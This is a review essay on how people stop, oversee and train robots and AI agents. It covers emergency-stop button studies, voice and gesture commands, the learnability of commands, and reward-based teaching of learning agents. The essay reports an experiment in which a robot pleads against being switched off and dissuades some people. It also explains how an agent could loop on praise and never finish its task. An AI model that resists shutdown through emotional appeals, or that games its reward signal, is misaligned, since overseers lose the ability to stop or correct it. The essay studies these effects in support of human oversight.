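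### The button and the rules for it

Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed only the last part of the response, the hand's movement to the stop button. Twelve men aged 21 to 30, none of whom had worked in robot programming or maintenance, watched from behind a plywood barrier as a robot repeated a task. They held down a touch pad with three fingers until the robot moved erratically, then let go and hit the stop button. A timer recorded the interval between releasing the pad and hitting the button.

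Collins strongly warned the men that the robot often malfunctioned and had been in place for only thirty days. They practised twenty stops, then each made sixty recorded ones, using buttons of two sizes in ten positions.

The men were quickest when the button was on the front of the pendant, where the hand could travel in one direction. Their average time there was as short as 0.110 seconds, compared with up to 0.169 seconds for a small button on the left side. They were faster with a one-inch button than with a half-inch one in every position, by about 0.01 seconds on average. These differences are real but small. An arm moving at 25 cm/s would travel about 1.5 cm further with the slowest arrangement than with the fastest.

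A larger button also helped much less than Helander and Karwan's formula predicts. Under the formula, halving the button's width adds 50 milliseconds or more when the hand starts at least an inch from the larger button. Size may have mattered less because a fingertip is about half an inch wide, so it can miss the centre of a small button and still press it. A guard against accidental presses can matter more than size, since people are slower to press a guarded button and more often fail to press it at all.

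At the time, according to Collins, manufacturers put the stop button on the front, top or sides of a pendant as they saw fit. A draft American standard required the button to be red, unobstructed, easy to reach and wired into the hardware, but did not specify its position or minimum size. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, mainly covers what the button does. The emergency stop must be available at all times, take priority over the machine's other functions, and work with a single human action. Resetting the button must not by itself restart the machine. Under the standard, the emergency stop is a backup to guards and other protection and cannot replace them.

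These rules leave the worker little to choose when she stops the machine. She does not have to pick from a list or find the right menu, and no other instruction to the machine can override hers. Requiring a separate restart sensibly protects against the machine starting again unexpectedly, but it also adds a little to the nuisance of each false stop, which Helander and Karwan thought might make workers hesitate.

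Even trained operators who use robots every day can find the controls hard to reach or use. Helander spent six working days at a factory where two such operators ran robots that welded computer cabinets. About thirty times a day, an operator went up to the arm to clean its welding tip, and the best place to stand for that job was out of reach of the emergency stop. The factory also had two models of robot whose pendants had very different layouts, which confused the operators. The keys on one model's pendant gave no tactile feedback, so it was hard to tell whether a press had registered.

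A worker also can't be sure that her stop has worked just because the robot is motionless. Helander and Karwan cite Sugimoto and Kawaguchi, who listed five reasons why a robot might be standing still: someone triggered the emergency stop, someone pressed pause, the robot broke down, it finished its work, or its program is waiting for some condition before it moves again. Even experienced operators have trouble telling these apart, so they can't always judge when it is safe to approach.

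### Saying "stop" to a robot that takes orders

Robots that understand speech let people stop them without a button. *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of one at the Honda Research Institute Europe. The robot has two arms and a head with a screen that displays eyes, and a large language model interprets what people ask it to do. When it hears "stop", it breaks off its planning, puts down whatever it is holding and comes to rest, so the command is designed to leave it in a safe state.

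The 33 participants asked the robot to put an object on a plate, for instance the ketchup bottle on the red plate. In a third of the trials the robot did so. In another third it picked up the wrong object, and in the rest it took the right object to the wrong plate. The experimenters told participants to watch for mistakes and say "stop" if they saw one, but did not explain the robot's eyes. In half the trials the eyes only pointed at whatever the robot was attending to, and in the other half they also showed a small mirror image of it.

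With the mirror images, people stopped the robot after 9.47 seconds on average, compared with 10.32 without them. These times are measured from the start of the robot's action, so they include several seconds before anything went wrong and cannot be compared with the 0.53 seconds in Sugimoto's experiment. The mirror images reduced the average from 5.52 to 4.66 seconds for a wrong object, and from 15.76 to 14.58 for a wrong plate.

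The mirror images could have saved far more time than that. The robot looked at the plate well before it moved its arm there, and a few participants used this cue to stop the robot about ten seconds sooner than anyone did without the images. Most of the others seemed to notice early on that the robot's eyes showed the wrong plate, but they waited for the arm to confirm it. Krüger and colleagues suggest that the eyes showed what the robot was looking at but not why. A robot may look at a plate because it is about to use it or because it is scanning the table.

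Waiting may have been sensible, since nothing bad would happen if the wrong plate got a bottle. If delay could have done more harm, the participants might have spoken up sooner on the same evidence. The overseer of an agent that displays its next planned action faces the same difficulty, because she has to decide whether the agent will carry out a plan she dislikes.

Krüger and colleagues do not report how often people stopped correct actions, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from better evidence and how much, if any, from greater readiness to stop. The participants were mostly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, and two thirds of the actions they watched were wrong. Still, they had only a few minutes with the robot and could use a one-word command without training.

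### Halting a robot that has done nothing wrong

A stop command can also express a preference. In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2027), 41 people each sat in a chair while a humanoid robot 1.18 metres tall walked towards them at 0.4 metres per second. Each person clicked a mouse to stop the robot at the closest distance they found comfortable. They did not have to detect a fault or react to a surprise, because they knew the robot was coming, had practised once and were supposed to stop it every time. These participants were nearer to non-experts than the men in the pendant studies, as 27 of them had never interacted directly with a robot. Their average age was about 25, and they came from a university.

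The robot approached each person eight times, with its arms in four positions and in two rooms, one half as wide as the other. People stopped the robot at an average distance of 62 to 66 cm when its arms were down and about 98 cm when its arms were held straight out in front. The narrower room made people less comfortable but did not detectably change where they stopped the robot.

The researchers measured these distances from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, after the robot had stopped. The outstretched arms reached 45 cm further forward, but people added only 31 to 36 cm to the distance, so the robot's hands were closer to them than its chest had been when its arms were down. People may have judged the distance by the robot's body, or they may have judged it by the hands but not allowed enough for them. Gao and colleagues say their experiment cannot separate the effect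 of the robot's shape from people's feelings about it.

The differences between people were more striking. With the arms straight out, one person in five stopped the robot at more than 147 cm, about 50% farther than the average. The average is therefore a poor guide for a designer who wants to avoid needless stops, as it was for arm speeds in 1984.

Changing the robot's behaviour can also reduce needless stops. Gao and colleagues estimate that about 36% of people would stop a robot that came within 110 cm with its arms out, but no more than 20% would if it paused at 147 cm, lowered its arms and then walked on. They calculated this from the same data rather than running another trial with people. Designing a robot to avoid being stopped is reasonable when people stop it out of discomfort, but would be bad when they stop it to report a fault.

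### Reluctance to switch a robot off

In all the experiments described so far, people stopped the robot because an experimenter had told them to, and they had no reason to mind. Other researchers have asked whether people hesitate when being stopped seems bad for the robot.

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give Me Your Answer Do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play a game with a robot that looks like a cat and then switch it off. The robot was either clever or poor at the game, and either agreeable or disagreeable. People hesitated about three times as long before switching off the clever, agreeable robot as they did with the one that was neither. If either of these robots was faulty, it was the one people switched off sooner, but a robot's agreeable manner is no evidence that its next action is safe.

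Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) went further in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interacting persons from switching the robot off?* by having the robot object to being switched off. They analysed 85 people, who each completed tasks with a small humanoid robot. The robot chatted in a friendly, human way with some people and kept to the task with others. The experimenters then told each person that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged about half of them not to, and they had no warning that it would.

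Of the 43 people who heard the robot object to being switched off, 13 (30%) left it on. Some said they felt sorry for it, and others said they didn't want to go against its wishes. People whose robot had been businesslike until it objected hesitated longest. Horstmann and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that the emotional plea clashed with the impression those people had formed of the robot.

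The experiment shows that pity or politeness can keep a person from using a working switch, and improving the button would not prevent that. A machine does not need feelings to have this effect, since a recorded sentence was enough. The 30% figure does not estimate how many people would fail to stop a dangerous machine, because the robot was doing no harm, participants were free to choose, and some may have left it on out of curiosity.

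People may also fail to override a machine simply because it appears to be in charge. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly on the way. Later the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm sounded. The participants had not been told that the experiment included an emergency. All 26 followed the robot, including those it had guided badly a few minutes before.

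Participants only had to ignore the robot, not stop it, and leave by the door they had come in through. Some may have guessed that the fire was staged, in which case following the robot carried no risk. Others may have taken it for safety equipment that would lead them to a better exit. But in small follow-up trials, the robot directed people towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most still did not go back the way they had come.

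## Studies of how easily people learn commands

In most of the robot experiments, participants were told which command to use, and often practised it first. Someone who installs an agent at home may not look for its stop command until they need it. Learnability is how quickly new users learn to use an interface correctly, and how well they remember how to use it. Most of the relevant research is about gestures and spoken commands for touch screens, robots and drones rather than AI agents. But much of it included people with no technical training, and some compares stop with other commands, such as "turn left".

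### Measuring learnability

Researchers measure first-use success, the share of people who give the right command on their first attempt without help. They also count errors over repeated trials to see how fast people improve, and test people again after a delay to measure retention.

These measures can give very different impressions of the same interface. Suppose ten people try the inbox agent. Seven find the pause command at once, all ten get it right by their third attempt, and six can still find it a month later. The agent's maker could truthfully report that everyone learned the command within three attempts. But six in ten is the relevant figure for a woman who installed the agent a month ago and now sees it delete her landlord's message.

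Retention matters especially for stop commands because people seldom use them. If an agent goes wrong twice a year, its owner gets only two chances a year to practise stopping it, and owners of more reliable agents get even fewer.

### Asking people to invent the commands

The elicitation method gives a rough idea of how often people will succeed on first use, before anyone builds the interface. In *User-Defined Gestures for Surface Computing*, Wobbrock, Morris and Wilson (2009) showed 20 people an effect on a touch-screen table, such as an object moving across it, and asked each person to make the gesture that would cause it. The table didn't try to recognise the gestures, so nobody could fail. Each person did this for 27 commands, once with one hand and once with two. The participants included a steelworker, a musician and a restaurant host, and none had used an iPhone or anything like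 it.

Researchers then sort the gestures for each command into groups of identical ones and calculate an agreement score:

A = (n₁ ÷ N)² + (n₂ ÷ N)² + …

N is the number of gestures people proposed for the command, and n₁, n₂ and so on are the sizes of the groups of matching gestures. Suppose ten people each invent a gesture for "stop" and another for "go left". For "stop", eight hold up a palm and two cross their arms. For "go left", the gestures fall into groups of four, three, two and one.

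- Stop: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- Go left: 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30

The score is the chance that two gestures drawn at random from those collected will match, when the same one can be drawn twice. Complete agreement scores 1. If ten people each made a different gesture, the score would be 0.10, not 0, because each gesture can match itself. The score can therefore slightly overstate agreement in a small study.

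A designer would probably rather know what share of people would succeed at their first attempt if the interface accepted only the most popular gesture. In the example, 80% would succeed for stop and 40% for left. Papers often report only the score, but the share who made the most popular gesture always lies between the score and its square root. A score of 0.30 therefore means between 30% and 55% of people would succeed.

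A high score can also arise by chance, one of the problems Tsandilas (2018) examines in *Fallacies of Agreement*. If people can think of only two gestures for a command and choose between them by coin toss, the score will be about 0.5 even though they have no preference.

Wobbrock and colleagues found an average score of 0.32 for one-handed gestures. They then built a set from the most popular gestures, often accepting several for the same command. When people had proposed the same gesture for two commands, the researchers assigned it to the command for which more people had proposed it. The final 48 gestures covered 57% of those people had proposed, so the other 43% of their first attempts would have done nothing or triggered a different command. New users might do worse, since the researchers fitted the set to the same 20 people.

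Experts were not good at predicting what these people would do. The three researchers had designed their own gestures before the study. Each had thought of only 43.5% of the gestures in the final set, and together they had thought of 61%.

Repeating the study now would probably produce different gestures, since most people have used touch screens for years. Even in 2009, people borrowed from what they knew. About 72% of the gestures resembled using a mouse, and most people closed a window by tapping an imaginary button in its top right corner. An agent's stop button may likewise be easiest to find if it looks like the stop buttons people already use and sits in the same place.

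### Agreement on stop and on other commands

The touch-screen study had no stop command, but it included undo. Undo was the only command that all three researchers gave the highest possible rating for conceptual complexity. People generally agreed less on gestures for the commands that the researchers had rated as complex. They also took about 15 seconds to begin a gesture for a complex command, compared with about 8 seconds for a simple one. Nobody was hurrying them, but an agent that acts every 3 seconds would take five more actions in that time.

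Cauchard, E and colleagues (2015), in *Drone & Me*, did test stop. They took 19 people outdoors one at a time and gave them 18 tasks to do with a small drone. Each task was on a card, which the participant read aloud before doing whatever felt natural to make the drone comply. An experimenter with a remote control then flew the drone accordingly. The agreement scores varied widely:

| Task | Gesture | Voice |
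|---|---|---|
| Stop moving | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Stop beside me | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Fly closer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Stop following me | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Fly sideways, a little | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Fly sideways, a long way | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Fly higher | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Land | 0.28 | 1.16 |

Everyone who gestured for the drone to stop moving made the same gesture. The scores mean that at most 56% to 63% of them made the same gesture for flying sideways. People also agreed much less about how to stop the drone from following them than about how to stop it from moving. Stopping it from following them is closer to redirecting it, because they had to convey which of its activities should end.

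A drone that stops moving is still in the air. It is usually safer on the ground, but the overseer has to tell it to land, and people's gestures for landing had one of the lowest scores. Several participants said they would like a separate control for an emergency landing.

The voice scores are less informative than the gesture scores. Participants had just read the name of the task aloud, so it isn't surprising that many then used the same words. Only 38% of interactions involved sound, or about seven people per task on average. In a few cases, Cauchard and colleagues also counted each part of a sequence separately, which is how "land" could score more than 1.

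Thirteen of these 19 participants had trained in engineering or computer science, so they were not typical of future drone owners. But agreement about natural commands does not seem to be limited to Americans. *Drone & Wo* (E, E and colleagues, 2017), a replication in China, also found high agreement for many interactions, although people there combined voice and gesture more often.

Technical experience may not much affect how far people agree on which gesture to use for a command. In *User-Defined Body Gestures for Navigational Control of a Humanoid Robot* (Obaid, Häring and colleagues, 2012), 35 people invented gestures for eleven commands to a small humanoid robot. Seventeen of them knew something about robots or gesture tracking, and the other 18 didn't. Both groups had an average agreement score of 0.23, which means that on average between 23% and 48% of people chose the most popular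 gesture. But people without technical experience more often acted out the movement they wanted with their whole body, for instance by sitting down to make the robot sit.

A command that everyone knows can still fail if the machine doesn't recognise it. In a later paper, *A Framework for User-Defined Body Gestures to Control a Humanoid Robot*, Obaid, Kistler and colleagues tested software that read gestures through a depth camera. They showed 22 people each gesture on video, let them practise and then had them perform it twice. The software recognised 32 of the 44 stop gestures, in which a person held out an open hand, missed 7 and misclassified 5. It recognised fewer than half of the gestures for turning.

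The software also registered a stop only after the hand had stayed out for at least a second. In that time, a robot arm moving at 25 cm/s, the limit in the old American standard, would travel 25 cm. Designers could shorten the delay, but the software might then register ordinary movements as stop commands more often. A physical button avoids this trade-off if the overseer can reach it.

### Left, right and back

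If a household robot is facing its owner and she tells it to go left, the command is ambiguous because her left is the robot's right. The ambiguity disappears if she stands behind the robot and faces the same way.

Remote-controlled cars have the same problem. Pushing the stick left sends the car to the driver's left when it is driving away, but to the driver's right when it is coming back. Engineers call a control and a display compatible when moving the control makes the thing on the display move the way the user expects. The stick and the car are compatible only when the car is driving away, even though the stick works perfectly throughout.

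Obaid and colleagues had participants stand facing the robot and recorded whose viewpoint each gesture took. Some people pointed to their own right when they wanted the robot to move towards that side of the room. Others pointed to their own left to send it the same way, because that side of the room was on the robot's left. Gestures from the person's viewpoint, from the robot's viewpoint and from neither each made up about 27% to 42% of the total in both groups.

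Based on these shares, a robot that always assumed the same viewpoint would misread at least about two in five of the gestures for which viewpoint mattered. This is a rough estimate, not a measured error rate, because an experimenter made the robot do the right thing whatever the participant did. Real users would see the robot go the wrong way and correct it, so they would probably make fewer errors after the first few attempts.

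People can agree on a spoken command and still mean different directions by it. In the drone study, voice commands for a long sideways flight had a perfect agreement score. If everyone who spoke had said "go left", the score would be perfect even if half of them meant the drone's left and the other half meant their own.

The stop gesture, an open hand held towards the robot, lacks the ambiguity of direction gestures because it means the same from either side. A mistaken direction can also do more damage than a mistaken stop, because the robot may move towards the person it was supposed to avoid.

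Obaid and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, giving the robot two modes, one for each viewpoint. But then the overseer has to remember which mode the robot is in, and may not know if another family member used the controls last. It might be simpler to refer to a visible landmark, as in "go towards the window". That takes longer to say, and the robot has to be able to locate the window, but the command doesn't depend on whether "left" means the overseer's left or the robot's.

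"Back" is also ambiguous because it could tell a moving robot to retreat, return to where it started or undo what it just did. Suppose a robot has carried a glass to the edge of a table and put it down. If its owner says "go back", she may want it to pick the glass up again or to roll away from the table, which would leave the glass on the edge.

The back button in a browser causes a similar problem. Once an agent has ordered a sofa, going back a page shows the order form again but doesn't cancel the order. An overseer who sees the form might reasonably believe she has undone the purchase and do nothing more.

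In the touch-screen study, "previous" and "undo" were separate commands, and participants settled on a different gesture for each. They drew a line across an object to go to the previous one and made a scratching-out motion to undo. But they had just watched an animation of the effect they were supposed to produce and heard a recorded voice describe it. An overseer sees only the problem and has to work out which of the two effects she needs.

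### Remembering commands until the next day

If people disagree about which commands are natural, designers could let each user invent her own. Nacenta, Kamber and colleagues (2013), in *Memorability of Pre-designed & User-defined Gesture Sets*, tested how well people remember gestures they made up. In each of three experiments, participants learned gesture commands for an image editor, a web browser and a word processor. They invented the gestures for one program, for another learned gestures that two of the researchers had designed, and for the third learned gestures assigned to commands at random. The next day, they had to produce the right gesture for each command.

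| People | Commands per program | Own gestures | Designed gestures | Random gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 97% | 82% | 52% |
| 9 | 22 | 94% | 89% | 55% |
| 18 | 22 | 79% | 55% | 25% |

People remembered their own gestures best in all three experiments, although the five-point difference in the second could easily be due to chance. In the first experiment, they spent longer inventing gestures than learning them. The researchers made the times roughly equal in the second and third experiments, so extra study time cannot explain the large difference in the third.

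The third experiment also found that a little practice helped people remember commands. Participants took a practice test on half of the commands straight after learning them, and saw the correct gesture after each answer. The next day, they remembered 68% of the designed gestures they had practised and 41% of those they had not. For their own gestures, the figures were 85% and 72%. An agent could offer similar practice by asking a new user to pause it and undo a harmless action before it starts work.

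When people got a gesture wrong, they had usually matched the wrong gesture to the command rather than forgotten a detail, such as how many fingers to use. The number of these mix-ups also explained most of the difference between the three kinds of gesture. Confusing two commands could be worse for an overseer than forgetting how to stop the agent, because she may approve an action she means to block instead of realizing that she has to look for help.

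The experiments probably made such confusions rarer than they would be in ordinary use, because Nacenta and colleagues avoided commands that resembled one another. For example, they left undo out of the image editor and the word processor because the browser already had "go to previous page". An overseer who needs both back and undo would have to distinguish two similar commands that the experiments did not include together.

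Participants also had far more commands to remember than the user of a simple agent would. Three or four commands might be easy to remember, but this depends on whether they make sense to the user. *User-Defined Gestural Interaction* found that people seemed to have trouble recalling more than two abstract gestures, even though they had created the gestures themselves.

*Comparing memorability of gesture sets in an extended reality application*, a later study with an augmented-reality headset, gives another reason not to choose gestures by popularity. People recalled about 89% of the gestures they had invented and 73% of those designed by experts, but only 60% of a set researchers had compiled by elicitation. So the gesture most people think of first may not be the one a particular person remembers. Anderson (2014) also found, in *Gesture Learning in Human Computer Interaction*, that the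 same person may define different gestures for the same task.

Personalised commands are a poor choice for stopping a robot. If a woman's robot stops only when she taps her elbow twice, a visitor who sees it heading for the stairs can't stop it. One stop command that everyone knows would be better, and people could still personalise the other commands.

### What a few signs can teach

A new user may also need to learn how the machine behaves. In *Language-free graphical signage improves human performance and reduces anxiety when working collaboratively*, Eimontaite, Gwilt and colleagues (2018) tested whether wordless signs could teach this to people working with a robot arm. They asked 90 students and staff at a British university to retrieve six bolts from a bank of 18 narrow tubes. The arm could reach into the tubes, but a person had to guide it by hand to the right one, and nobody explained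 how to operate it.

Thirty participants had signs showing, for example, that the arm moved slowly, that they could touch it and that it needed only a gentle push. Another thirty had signs in the same style about irrelevant matters, such as the temperature at which the robot worked best. The rest had no signs.

People with the relevant signs retrieved a bolt on 65% of their attempts, compared with 49% in each of the other groups. Irrelevant signs were no better than none, so the improvement must have come from what the relevant signs showed. The signs made no detectable difference to how long a successful attempt took. Of the people who had the relevant signs, 70% agreed that they were confusing.

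The arm stopped automatically if someone pushed it too hard or moved it too fast or too far, and a lab assistant then had to restart it. People with the relevant signs caused fewer of these stops. This is useful for training overseers, because people who know how a machine normally behaves are less likely to trigger its safeguards by accident. They may also notice abnormal behavior sooner, but the experiment did not test this. None of the signs showed people how to stop the robot themselves.

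### The defibrillator study

The best-known evidence that a short lesson can be enough comes from emergency medicine. An automated external defibrillator is a portable machine that can restore a normal heartbeat with an electric shock. Gundry and colleagues (1999) had sixth-graders, paramedics and emergency technicians use one in a mock cardiac arrest. The children took an average of 90 seconds from reaching the scene to delivering the shock, and the professionals took 67, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *The Shocking Truth*.

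The children first had one minute of instruction, according to Clinica's *AEDs (automated external defibrillators) found to be child friendly*, so *The Shocking Truth* isn't quite right to call them untrained. CBS News reported that there were 15 children and that the instruction covered how to remove the electrode pads and where to place them. The result therefore shows what children can do after a very short lesson on the steps that the machine can't perform for them.

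The children took about a third longer than the professionals, but the 23-second difference matters little if the professionals are several minutes away. *AED Use by Untrained Bystanders* explains that, without resuscitation by a bystander, the chance of survival falls sharply with every minute between the collapse and the shock.

A defibrillator analyses the heart's rhythm and advises a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock could correct. A child using one has to recognise that a person has collapsed, attach the pads and follow the prompts, but doesn't have to judge whether a shock is the right treatment. In the mock emergency, the children didn't even have to recognise the collapse, because the experimenters took them to a patient who plainly needed help. The study therefore doesn't show that a minute's instruction could also prepare someone to supervise an AI agent.

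Most agents leave the overseer to judge when to stop them. To work like the defibrillator, an agent would need a detector that checked each planned action and alerted her when to press stop. She would then be about as reliable as the detector, at least for actions she couldn't judge herself. Harmful actions by software agents are harder to detect than heart rhythms that need a shock, because a rhythm means much the same in every patient, while deleting a message may be right for one user and wrong for another.

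Longer courses can teach children more than the few steps needed to use a defibrillator. In *Eighth grade students become proficient at CPR and use of an AED*, Kelley, Richman and colleagues evaluated a one-hour course that taught two school classes to give chest compressions and use a defibrillator. They concluded that the students became proficient, but students who are proficient shortly after a course may no longer be when someone collapses, because resuscitation skills commonly fade within months without practice.

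The defibrillator prompts the user through the steps, which protects against some of this forgetting. An agent's interface can do the same with labels such as "Pause now, nothing will be lost" or "Restore the last 12 messages", so the user can read what each button does when she needs it. If the button shows only a curved arrow, she has to remember what she learned when she installed the program.

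### Knowing when to use a command

In nearly all of these studies, participants were told what effect to produce. The studies therefore measured whether people knew a command, not whether they would have recognised when to use it.

Suppose that 95 of 100 people can find an agent's pause button when asked, but only 50 press it when the agent starts deleting personal mail. At least 45 of the 50 who didn't press it knew where it was. A better label or another lesson could help at most the other 5.

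Training can also change how closely people check a machine. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had people run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some encountered wrong diagnoses during training. In the main experiment, these people checked the aid's advice more thoroughly before following it, although they still did not check everything they should have.

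Merely telling people to be suspicious mostly shifts their criterion. Closer checking can also raise their sensitivity, because someone who opens a message before deciding whether the agent was right to delete it has better evidence.

A designer could apply this by staging a few mistakes in an agent's tutorial. The inbox agent might pretend to delete a message from a landlord and then show the user what she would have seen if she had opened it. The mistakes would have to vary, because if every one involved a landlord, she might learn to look for messages from landlords and still overlook a deleted fraud warning from her bank.

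Deciding how many mistakes to stage is harder. If every fifth action in a tutorial is wrong, the user gets plenty of practice but may come to expect far more errors than the agent really makes. She will probably check less after a few weeks in which nearly every action is fine. Drivers, similarly, may need more than one practice takeover to stay ready for the next. People who use coding agents every day practice on real mistakes, but only on the ones they notice.

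## Experiments in which untrained people correct learning machines

A stop command halts an ordinary robot without changing how it behaves afterward. A machine that learns also uses the command as evidence of what the person wants, so one button press can affect what it does a week later. It may therefore obey a correction perfectly and still draw the wrong inference from it.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions, receives a score after each one and gradually takes the high-scoring actions more often. Usually a programmer writes the rule that produces the scores. Here they come from a person who doesn't need to know how to program and who signals "good" or "bad". In some versions, the person can also block an action, point at an object or push a robot's arm.

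### Teaching a virtual robot to bake

Thomaz (2006), in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, had 18 people play a computer game in which a virtual robot called Sophie learned to bake a cake. Sophie began by acting more or less at random with flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. One successful recipe took 28 actions, and some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, ended the attempt. Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal published an article on this work, *Teachable robots*, in 2008.

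Players dragged the mouse up to reward the robot, Sophie, and down to punish it. They could also click on an object to tie a reward to it. Thomaz said they couldn't give Sophie instructions, but 15 of the 18 players tried to. They tied rewards to the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up.

Sophie's learning rule had no way to take the hint:

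new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward + 0.75 × best value available next − old value)

Suppose every value starts at zero. Sophie turns to face the shelf, and a player gives the bowl a reward of 1, intending it to mean "pick that up". The rule applies the reward to the action Sophie has just taken, so the value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3 and the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The next time, Sophie is more likely to turn to the shelf but no more likely to pick up the bowl once it gets there.

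Players also gave more rewards than punishments, with positive signals making up 69.8% of a player's total on average. Most did so even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie was getting little right. Some told Thomaz that they thought encouragement would work better. When players had a way to reward the robot directly, rewards and punishments evened out, according to MacQuarrie's (2012) student summary of the 2008 article. This suggests that some of the rewards were meant to encourage Sophie.

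Encouragement can keep a machine from finishing its task if the machine treats it as reward to maximize. If 70% of signals are +1 and 30% are −1, the machine earns 0.4 points per action on average, whatever it does. Suppose finishing the cake earns 10 points and ends the game. If the machine discounts rewards by a quarter for each step of delay, as Sophie did, never finishing is worth 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 1.6 points, so it should finish. If it discounts them by only 1% per step, never finishing is worth 0.4 ÷ 0.01 = 40 points, which is more than it would earn by finishing. Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

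Players changed how they gave rewards as they watched the robot. They gave about 0.77 rewards per action overall, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session. Many said they noticed that their feedback was helping. They also gradually stopped attaching rewards to objects because it seemed to make no difference. The learning rule did in fact ignore the object.

These players weren't all non-experts. They rated their experience of machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, and the ratings varied widely. But people who knew more about the method should have been less likely to misuse the reward channel, so the rate of misuse among beginners is probably at least 15 out of 18.

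### Adding guidance and an undo response

Thomaz then let players guide the robot, Sophie, by right-clicking on an object to draw its attention there, so they could use rewards only for what Sophie had already done. In another experiment, 97 people played over the web with only rewards and punishments. For some of them, Sophie responded to a clear punishment by reversing its last action where it could, such as by putting down an object it had just picked up.

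| Average per player | Rewards only | With guidance | Rewards only (web) | With undo (web) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions needed | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Failed attempts | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Different situations visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

The two experiments had different players, so the web results are comparable only with each other.

Guidance reduced the number of actions by 55%. The reduction was only 39% when an expert trained the robot by a strict procedure, so ordinary players seem to have gained more from guidance. Players with guidance had fewer failures in total because they needed about half as many attempts (14.6 instead of 28.5), but a larger share of their attempts failed, roughly four in five compared with two in three.

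The undo response cut failures by 37%, but the 12% reduction in actions could be due to chance. The robot, Sophie, took "bad" to also mean "go back", so players didn't choose to undo anything themselves. That was usually a good guess in a kitchen where turning round or putting down a spoon did no harm, but some actions, such as adding eggs to flour, couldn't be undone.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes an experiment outside games, in which Suay and Chernova had people guide a real robot while watching it by webcam. Guidance helped more when the robot had more situations to learn about. The survey reports that the undo response had been tested only on a virtual agent.

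Thomaz also found a simple way to get guidance when it was most useful. In one version, before acting, Sophie looked at the objects it might use. Players gave more guidance when Sophie had many options than when it had few. They could see when the robot needed help without reading a log or knowing how it learned.

### Signals that arrive late

By the time a person responds to something a fast machine has done, the machine is usually doing something else. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* describes TAMER, a system Knox and Stone designed to allow for this delay. They wanted anyone who understood a task to be able to teach it, whatever their programming skill. People used an early version to teach a machine Tetris.

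Suppose a machine takes one action per second and the person presses "bad" at 3.2 seconds. If her delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 2 seconds, she must be objecting to something that happened between 1.2 and 2.7 seconds.

| Action | Time | Time inside the window | Share of the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–1 s | 0 s | 0% |
| B | 1–2 s | 0.8 s | 53% |
| C | 2–3 s | 0.7 s | 47% |
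| D | 3–4 s | 0 s | 0% |

She can't have been judging D, the machine's current action, so TAMER divides the blame among the recent actions according to how likely each is to have prompted the signal. One press isn't enough to tell whether B or C was the mistake. But if it was B, B will receive blame again the next time it occurs, probably next to a different action, and its total will exceed C's.

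TAMER learns to predict how the trainer would judge each action, then takes the one it predicts she would rate highest. Knox, Stone and Breazeal argue that it needn't add up future rewards, because a trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she judges it. Ignoring future rewards removes the incentive to go round in circles for praise, but it makes TAMER rely heavily on the trainer's judgement, which is a weakness when she doesn't know the subject.

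Sophie's players would have caused a different problem for TAMER, which treats feedback as a judgment of what the machine has just done. If a player pressed "good" at 3.2 seconds to urge the machine towards the next object, TAMER would credit B and C. Calculating delays can't fix this because the signal comes before the action it is meant to encourage, but a separate guidance button can if people use it.

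### What silence means

People give no feedback on most of a learning machine's actions. Loftin and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Behaviors via Human-Delivered Discrete Feedback*, argued that a lack of feedback can still be informative, because trainers differ in when they withhold it. Some mostly reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mostly punish bad actions and ignore good ones.

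Suppose a trainer rewards 70% of good actions and punishes 20% of bad ones. She is silent after 30% of good actions and 80% of bad ones. If an action was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, her silence lowers the chance that it was good to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.8), or about 27%. If she instead rewards 20% of good actions and punishes 70% of bad ones, her silence raises the chance to about 73%. A machine has to learn which kind of trainer it has before it can learn anything from her silence.

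If an overseer's only command is stop, her silence looks like approval. That is a reasonable reading if she is watching. In the earlier inbox example, an overseer who reads every entry stops 80% of the harmful actions, so her silence lowers the chance that an action was harmful from 1% to about 0.2%. If she reads only three entries in ten, her silence lowers it only to about 0.8%, and if she reads none, it doesn't lower it at all.

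*DQN-TAMER* presents a learning method that models a person whose feedback is delayed and unpredictable and eventually stops. The method combines this feedback with ordinary rewards for completing the task. It outperformed its baselines in a simulated maze and a simulated taxi game. A simpler remedy for an inbox agent would be to record which entries were on the screen, though a person may not read everything shown there.

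### Signals that depend on how the learner is doing

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found that people's feedback on a machine's action depended on how the machine was currently behaving, as well as on the action itself. Similarly, a teacher may praise a beginner for something she would criticise in an advanced student.

A person's feedback on the same action can change as the learner improves, which misleads a machine that treats each signal as a fixed fact about the action. Suppose an action is worth 5 points. When the learner's usual behaviour is worth 2, the person rewards the action because it is 3 points better than she expected. Once the usual behaviour improves to 7, she punishes the same action because it is now 2 points worse than she expected. A machine that averaged the two signals would value the action at close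 to zero.

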